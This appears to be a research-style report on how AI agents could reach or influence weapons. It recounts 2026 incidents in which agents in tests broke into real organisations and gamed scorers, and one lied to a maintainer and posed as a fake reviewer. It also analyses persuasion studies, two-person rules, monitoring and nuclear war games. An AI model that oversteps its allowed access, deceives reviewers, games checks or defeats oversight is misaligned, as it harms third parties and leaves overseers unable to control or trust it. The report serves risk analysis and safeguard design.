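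OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible. Stuck agents found ways to leave messages for each other in the shared package store and to use its internet connection. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

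According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of its computers, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents later gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents were trying to score well on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, but also says many of them carried on with the attack because of the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained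 the flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In any weapon system that relies on approval, the protection gained by making an agent wait for permission likewise depends on how reliably the system can check who gave it.

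OpenAI had chances to intervene earlier. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After agents crashed the package store on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new way to exchange messages and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

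Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI then blocked the test, removed the package store from that research environment, and stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack. It also paused some training of models intended for release. The company now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

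OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they may work less well on an unfamiliar one. The 27 June alert also shows that detection is not enough if the people who respond let the run continue. More encouragingly, OpenAI found in a test it created afterwards that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

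The outside investigation was valuable but limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. OpenAI chose the period they examined, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted. The agreed scope left out the earlier training incidents and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR has since called for investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

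### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real organisations. Irregular, which also assessed Astra, had provided the test environments. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its released products.

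In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same domain name as a fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

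The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic says this fits a pattern of newer models behaving better, but rightly cautions that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

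Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its transcripts, starting on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July, about three months after the earliest incidents. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic has since promised more continuous monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on the companies that supply them, and has begun arranging an outside review by METR.

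Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That view is persuasive for the research model, which had false information and stopped when it detected the error, but much less so for Opus 4.7, which continued despite having enough evidence to correct the false information. Such problems also occur outside companies. AISI identified 19 events in one of its own tests in which agents exceeded the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI.

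### Injuries and weapons

No published account of these incidents or of the espionage campaign reports that an agent injured anyone, took control of machinery or reached a weapon.

This is fairly good evidence about serious accidents, since an explosion at a factory is hard to miss and investigators would look for the cause. A less direct injury could easily escape notice. If an intrusion damaged a hospital's records and a patient received the wrong drug, staff might never connect the mistake to an agent, particularly if they were as unaware of the intrusion as the organisations Anthropic contacted were of theirs.

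The record contains very little evidence about how secure weapons are, because the accounts describe no attempt to reach one. The agents in the tests searched wherever they seemed likely to find answers or clues. At OpenAI, they got past the barriers around their own test environment, which the company had tested beforehand. A military network may have much stronger barriers, but these incidents did not test any.

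The period is also short. No model had completed AISI's simulated industrial attack before May 2026, so agents with that ability have had only a few months to cause an accident.

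## Influence over people compared with physical access

An AI system with no connection to a weapon can still affect its use through the people who operate the weapon, by arguing with an officer or by putting false information into a report that the officer trusts. A person then carries out the act, so the possible failures and the safeguards that help differ from those for physical access.

### Six differences

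| | Direct access | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the act | The weapon, on the model's command | A person, who may believe that the act is right |
| Can anyone refuse? | Only a supervisor who notices in time and can intervene | Everyone whose consent the procedure requires |
| Speed | Seconds or less | Minutes to days for persuasion; seconds for a false report from a trusted source |
| Scale | Every weapon that accepts the model's commands | Everyone the model can contact, although each may refuse |
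| Traceability | Command records, if they survive | Messages, if anyone kept them, and people's memories |
| Legal responsibility | Disputed among commanders, officials and developers | Starts with the person who acted, and may extend to whoever deceived or threatened them |

The main protection is that a person might refuse. An officer can refuse a command because something seems wrong, while a launcher can reject one only for reasons its designers anticipated, such as a missing code. But a convincing false report may give the officer no reason to doubt the command.

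A model can hold thousands of conversations at once, which no human can do. This ability matters less for nuclear weapons than for elections, because few people can operate the weapons and strangers cannot easily message them while they are on duty. A model would also have to persuade each crew separately, unless it influenced someone whose orders many crews obey. An adviser to a national leader may therefore be a more worrying target than a launch officer.

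Responsibility is clearest when the officer knew what they were doing. An officer who is persuaded to launch without authority is still responsible for the launch. In many legal systems, an honest mistake about the facts or a grave threat can at least partly excuse a person, but a bribe cannot. If somebody set the model to deceive the officer, that person is responsible too.

The difficult case is a model that deceives people without being told to. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary practices for such "control incidents", according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The practices mainly concern how agents are trained and tested.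 They give investigators a shared category, but because they are voluntary, they cannot settle who is liable.

### Argument, deception, threats and payment

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Rational persuasion gives people evidence and leaves them free to examine it, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their reasoning. The researchers treat deception as a special case of manipulation, but coercion as separate because it restricts a person's choices.

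Honest argument fails when the case is weak or the listener knows better, but sometimes it ought to succeed. If a model points out a mistake in a missile warning and the officer stands down, the model has influenced the officer for the better. Blocking all argument would lose this benefit, but an institution can instead make certain acts depend on something that argument can't supply, such as the sealed codes that American launch crews check before they act.

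Unlike the other methods, deception works on loyal people who follow every rule. A careful officer may still carry out a disastrous order because it was based on false information. Deception fails when the target checks the claim against a source that the deceiver does not control.

Someone who receives a threat knows they have an enemy, and the threat can fail as soon as they report it. It also fails if they doubt that anyone will carry it out. A model would need some way to make the threat credible, such as embarrassing private information or a human accomplice.

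Someone who takes a bribe knows they are doing wrong, and may keep the money without doing what they were paid to do. A bribe also leaves a financial trail, and a model cannot pay one without access to money or to someone who has it. Withholding payment tools from an agent is therefore a fairly direct safeguard against bribery, though it does not stop the agent from lying to people.

The large experiments on persuasion cover argument and some forms of manipulation. Researchers cannot ethically make serious threats against participants, so there is little comparable evidence about threats.

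### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest of these studies and reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked by text with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

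Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Giving models information about the individual participant added less than half a point, which is some evidence against the fear that models will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to them. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, a larger model.

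Later training made more difference than size. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computation in a model's main training would add 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. In another test, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. So someone who wanted a persuasive model would not need a leading developer's cooperation.

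The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's persuasive effect remained.

### Models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people, which the 2025 study did not do. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions and the same kind of 100-point scale. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a model.

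The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
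|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their scores improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

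The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and delays, the models did no better than the coached debaters and dropped from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12.

Across all the groups, more claims were associated with more persuasion, and accurate claims had no clear advantage over inaccurate ones. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. How strongly they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. If an investigator later asked people like these whether a model had misled them, their answers would be unreliable.

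The chat interface probably limited the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The experiments did not test them face to face or with people who already trusted them, so the comparison is strongest for text conversations between strangers.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A model that changed an officer's opinion in spring might therefore have to change it again by winter. But fading does not reduce the danger if the officer takes an irreversible action straight after the conversation.

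### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either.

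In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects that included nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

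The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. The instruction to provide information about the issue had been the best of eight strategies for changing opinions in earlier work, but it was the worst for getting signatures. The correlation estimate is imprecise because the first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation type, so its value of 0.05 would be compatible with a true value of about 0.5. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a change of opinion as a measure of what someone will do.

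The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the cause, but they increased signing mainly among those who already did. If the same pattern held for soldiers, a model would more easily push a sympathetic officer to act than convert a loyal one. Screening staff before they get access to weapons would then protect against models as well as human recruiters.

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation directly in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants discussed them with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which was instructed to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, and a third group read one-sided information cards instead.

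On public policy, the model with manipulative instructions used techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The manipulative instructions did help in some comparisons on investments and health. Overall, a monitor that counted manipulative phrases would be a poor guide to whether a conversation had persuaded someone. Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. If findings do not carry over reliably from one public to another, they are unlikely to carry over reliably to a missile crew.

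### Would any of this move a trained officer?

A shift of 13 points would take someone who rated a proposal at 5 out of 100 to 18, which is still firm opposition. Participants had little to lose by changing their minds, and the donors gave away pennies from a bonus they had just received. An officer asked to launch without authority would have to break a rule they had rehearsed, in front of a colleague, and risk going to prison and killing a great many people. The chance of persuading the officer is surely far lower than in a petition experiment, but it can't be estimated from these studies. The AI-box role-plays did involve people determined to refuse, but the evidence from them is anecdotal.

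Averages also understate one danger, because someone trying to gain control of a weapon needs to influence only one officer who has the right access and is unusually lonely, angry or already sympathetic.

The experiments are more relevant to an officer who follows the rules. When false warnings of a Soviet attack appeared in November 1979, bomber crews went to their aircraft because that was their job. Similarly, a model that produced a convincing false report could rely on an officer's training instead of having to overcome it. This makes it much more worrying that participants in the experiments rarely noticed false claims, and that false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. The model would not even need to persuade an officer who routinely accepts a program's recommendations.

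A model would have little time to argue an officer into a decision during an attack. An intercontinental attack might give about 30 minutes of warning, and a 14-minute conversation would take up roughly half of that. Missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive before the conversation ended. The model could instead persuade the officer over the preceding weeks, or supply one false fact at the critical moment.

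The test with shortened and delayed replies suggests a practical safeguard, which is to let an AI system send an officer only brief messages in a fixed format. The system then couldn't make the large number of claims that made models more persuasive than debaters. A short message can still contain a lie, so the safeguard would also need some way to check what the message reports.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

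The closest thing to a real case comes from software. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to retrieve protected data from simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

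In that effort the agent tried to insert malicious code into myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had found the developer's email domain in its test environment and wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of a system in the test.

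Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but it takes effect only if the maintainer, the person in charge of the code, accepts it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent denied it, but later changed the code and claimed the harmful part was left over from private testing. It also created a second account under the name of a German engineer, from which it claimed to have reviewed the change and found it clean. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the agent then used the first account to thank the second for its supposedly independent review.

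Demir thought he was dealing with a human hacker. He told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (Carrier Management, 2026). He then ran the code in his own isolated environment and asked the Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. Both checks supported his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change for security reasons. The episode lasted 34.5 hours.

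AISI found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real harm, but it concluded that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance had prevented it where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or forbidden it to. In some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is less clear whether the agent thought it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", although it apparently went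 on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

AISI later tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from a summary of its work, which the researchers had edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often. It would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out. A simple misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely explanation.

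Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started partway through a run that had gone wrong, so the 83% is not a rate for ordinary use. But the gap between models suggests that training can make a large difference.

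Newer models can be more prone to such attacks. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, again without classifiers. It completed an unsanctioned attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra, too, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. AISI cautions that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

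The maintainer's job was much like that of an officer who approves proposed targets, since nothing happened without the maintainer's consent. But the maintainer could examine the code itself and had no deadline. An officer looking at a missile warning has minutes to decide and no safe way to test whether the warning is real. One refusal also doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse, let alone officers.

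### Two people and one false report

The fake engineer was meant to pass for a real second opinion. Two-person rules, such as the one that American launch crews follow, rely on real second opinions. A simple calculation shows how much these rules depend on the two opinions being independent.

Suppose an attack requires two people's consent, and each has an assumed 10% chance of giving way to an attempt at persuasion. If the two judge independently, an attempt to persuade both has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of success. As with the AI-box gatekeeper, 100 independent attempts would then give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

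If both people rely on the same false report and it deceives one of them, it may well deceive the other. One attempt can then succeed 10% of the time, as if there were only one person.

| Who must consent | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| Two people who judge independently | 1% | 63% |
| Three people who judge independently | 0.1% | About 10% |
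| Two or three people who rely on the same false report | Up to 10% | Up to more than 99.9% |

Even a small amount of shared information can make an attempt much more likely to succeed. If one attempt in five uses a report that both people rely on, and those attempts have a 10% chance of success instead of 1%, the average chance rises from 1% to 2.8% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%).

A two-person rule protects well against one officer who has gone mad, taken a bribe or fallen for an argument in a private conversation. It is much weaker against a false report that both officers read. Two members of a launch crew can confirm that an order is genuine, but they don't know independently whether an attack is under way.

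Adding a third person who reads the same report may not help at all, but a separate source of information would. If it exposed the false report nine times out of ten, the chance of success would fall from 10% back to 1%, the same as with two independent people. Satellites provided such a source in 1979, when they failed to confirm the missiles on the screens. Demir's trial run provided one for myNetwork, because the result did not depend on anything the two accounts had written. His question to Claude was a less independent check, since Anthropic had made both Claude and the model behind the attack.

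The 63% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of crews would always give way and the rest never would. A hundred attempts on one crew would then have a 1% chance of success, while one attempt on each of a hundred crews would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In that case, limiting how many crews a model can contact would be more useful than limiting how many messages it can send to each.

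Later attempts could also improve on earlier ones. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

Reporting reduces the chance that repeated attempts succeed. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 50% chance that someone reports it and the institution shuts the system down. Then, however many attempts the system would otherwise make, the chance that the two independent people ever give way falls to about 2% (0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.5)). If they rely on the same false information, it is still about 18%. Officers therefore need an easy way to report suspicious messages, and should not be penalized for reporting one that turns out to be harmless. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test, and is now adding monitoring that can block unsanctioned actions as they happen.

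## AI advice in military decisions, 2024 to 2026

AI software can change a military decision even when nobody is trying to deceive the person who makes it. An officer cannot look through thousands of images and messages, so decision-support software picks out a few, ranks them and attaches a level of confidence to each. One such system, the Maven Smart System, helps American forces find and identify targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), it let an Army corps do with 20 people roughly what had taken a staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

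### From an image to an approved target

Suppose drones photograph a region with 2,000 large vehicles, 40 of which are missile launchers. A model examines the images and flags 90% of the launchers, along with 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 36 launchers and about 39 other vehicles, so fewer than half of the flagged vehicles are launchers. An officer who sees only the flagged vehicles has no sign that the model missed four launchers.

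The software then ranks the 75 vehicles and displays the top 20. The order depends on the criteria its designers chose. If the formula gives more weight to vehicles that are easy to recognise, a launcher under camouflage may rank below a lorry in the open. The officer has to remember to check the distance to the nearest school if the formula leaves it out.

Each entry also has a number beside it, such as 92%. This might mean that 92 of every 100 such entries turn out to be launchers, or only that the image closely resembles the launchers in the training data. An officer who mistakes a resemblance score for the probability that the object is a launcher will be much too confident.

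The aircraft leave in half an hour, which allows 90 seconds for each of the 20 entries. The officer approves 15. A human was in the loop throughout, but the officer considered only 20 of the 2,000 vehicles, after the software had dealt with the rest.

People also choose the software's settings, such as how confident the model must be before it flags a vehicle as a launcher. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also flags more buses by mistake. In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, whoever set those levels may have affected more lives than the officers who approved individual strikes.

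### The first war games with language models

Besides sorting images, language models can recommend what a government should do next. Researchers have tested these recommendations mainly in war games because they cannot experiment on real crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight simulated nations by choosing actions from a fixed list. They tested five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, and scored each nation's escalation, counting severe actions much more heavily than mild ones. All five models escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict. Some built up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

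That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. Players first recommended rules of engagement and then a response to what followed, with 21 possible actions across the two moves. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

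The models' aggressiveness also changed depending on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or simply stated the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and giving the players different backgrounds and preferences did not make the models behave as such people would. These results are a reason not to use one model to imitate a group of advisers, because the simulated debate may add nothing to the model's first answer.

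### The King's College London study

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne published the study in February 2026, and it had not been peer-reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

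In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained "territory", and a lead of five points won the game. Four of the seven scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

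Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Once a model chose any nuclear action, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The opponent was not told that the change was an accident.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Full-scale nuclear attacks |
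|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Two, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | One, by choice |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits on the last turn, reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", and ordered a limited strike. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because the same scenarios always had deadlines.

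Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once it reached nuclear actions. An official who had found such a model reliable in low-stakes decisions would have little warning of how it might behave in a nuclear crisis.

### What the 95% figure counts

The press widely reported that AI models had used or threatened nuclear weapons in 95% of scenarios. The figure refers to 20 of the 21 games, but Payne uses it for two different results, and the coverage mixed them up. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for signalling, which includes merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Both sides did at least that in 95% of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for games in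 which at least one model fired a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the 21 games, but he counts every action numbered 450 or higher, including two threats, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. He reports that models made such threats before any nuclear use three times, so at most three games can have qualified on threats alone. Nuclear weapons therefore went off in 17 to 20 games, or 81 to 95%. The one game that did not qualify was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns.

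Some of this nuclear use may have been accidental. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and argues that Payne should not have included them in the models' totals. It also notes that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in at most 11% of its actions. Games averaged about 16 turns, and one such action by either side was enough for a game to count as one with nuclear use.

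Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time when an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure covers all nuclear actions, including warnings. For actions at or above 450, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. His main finding still holds after these corrections, since nuclear use was common in these games on any count. But only one model chose to destroy cities, and it did so once.

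### Why the models escalated

The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. The more aggressive side gained territory, so a concession nearly always meant losing territory. Threats against cities had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded the side that used one first. The scoring counted lost forces but not civilian deaths.

The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the instructions said that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, they said that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. A person who believed those instructions might have launched too. No people played the game, so there is no way to tell how much more aggressive the models were than human players would have been.

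Payne replies that the historical setting did not dictate the models' choices, because the three models played both sides and behaved very differently under the same rules. This is a fair defence of his finding that the models differ, but a weaker defence of the overall level of nuclear use, because rules that reward escalation could raise it for all three.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulation at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The models played out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and could describe any move they liked instead of picking from a list. At first the states avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms,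 the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by a game matter more than the models' dispositions. Other analysts blame the training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. Fiction may add to the problem, since a crisis that ends quietly makes a less interesting story. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and how the model chooses its moves.

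Their other games give the training explanation some support. In a set about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history like this would be a poor adviser in an unprecedented crisis. But training text alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 was so cautious without a deadline and so aggressive with one.

Even if League and Dawson are right about goals, the danger remains in practice, because a defence ministry would also give its model a goal. A ministry facing an attack would probably mention a deadline as well. The person writing the request might influence the advice in these ways without realising it. The models in these games were playing leaders, and a model asked only to list options might include concessions that it would never choose as a leader. A ministry can test its own model fairly easily by giving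 it the same crisis with different goals and deadlines and comparing the lists of options.

### How people weigh a machine's advice

Rivera and colleagues worried that officials would come to carry out a model's proposals with "minimal deliberation", leaving the model in charge in practice. Games played only by models cannot show whether people would do this.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more were better at judging when to follow it.

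In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the total includes trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

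They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. This is probably a poor measure of distrust, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Counting every easy round with AI advice would give about 524 trials for the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the reported total of 516. The rates are therefore weak evidence that ignoring good advice is a far bigger problem than following bad advice.

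The cadets' better results are encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain them. But the cadets were also better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The study adjusted for practice scores, but this cannot rule out other differences between people who choose West Point and those who do not.

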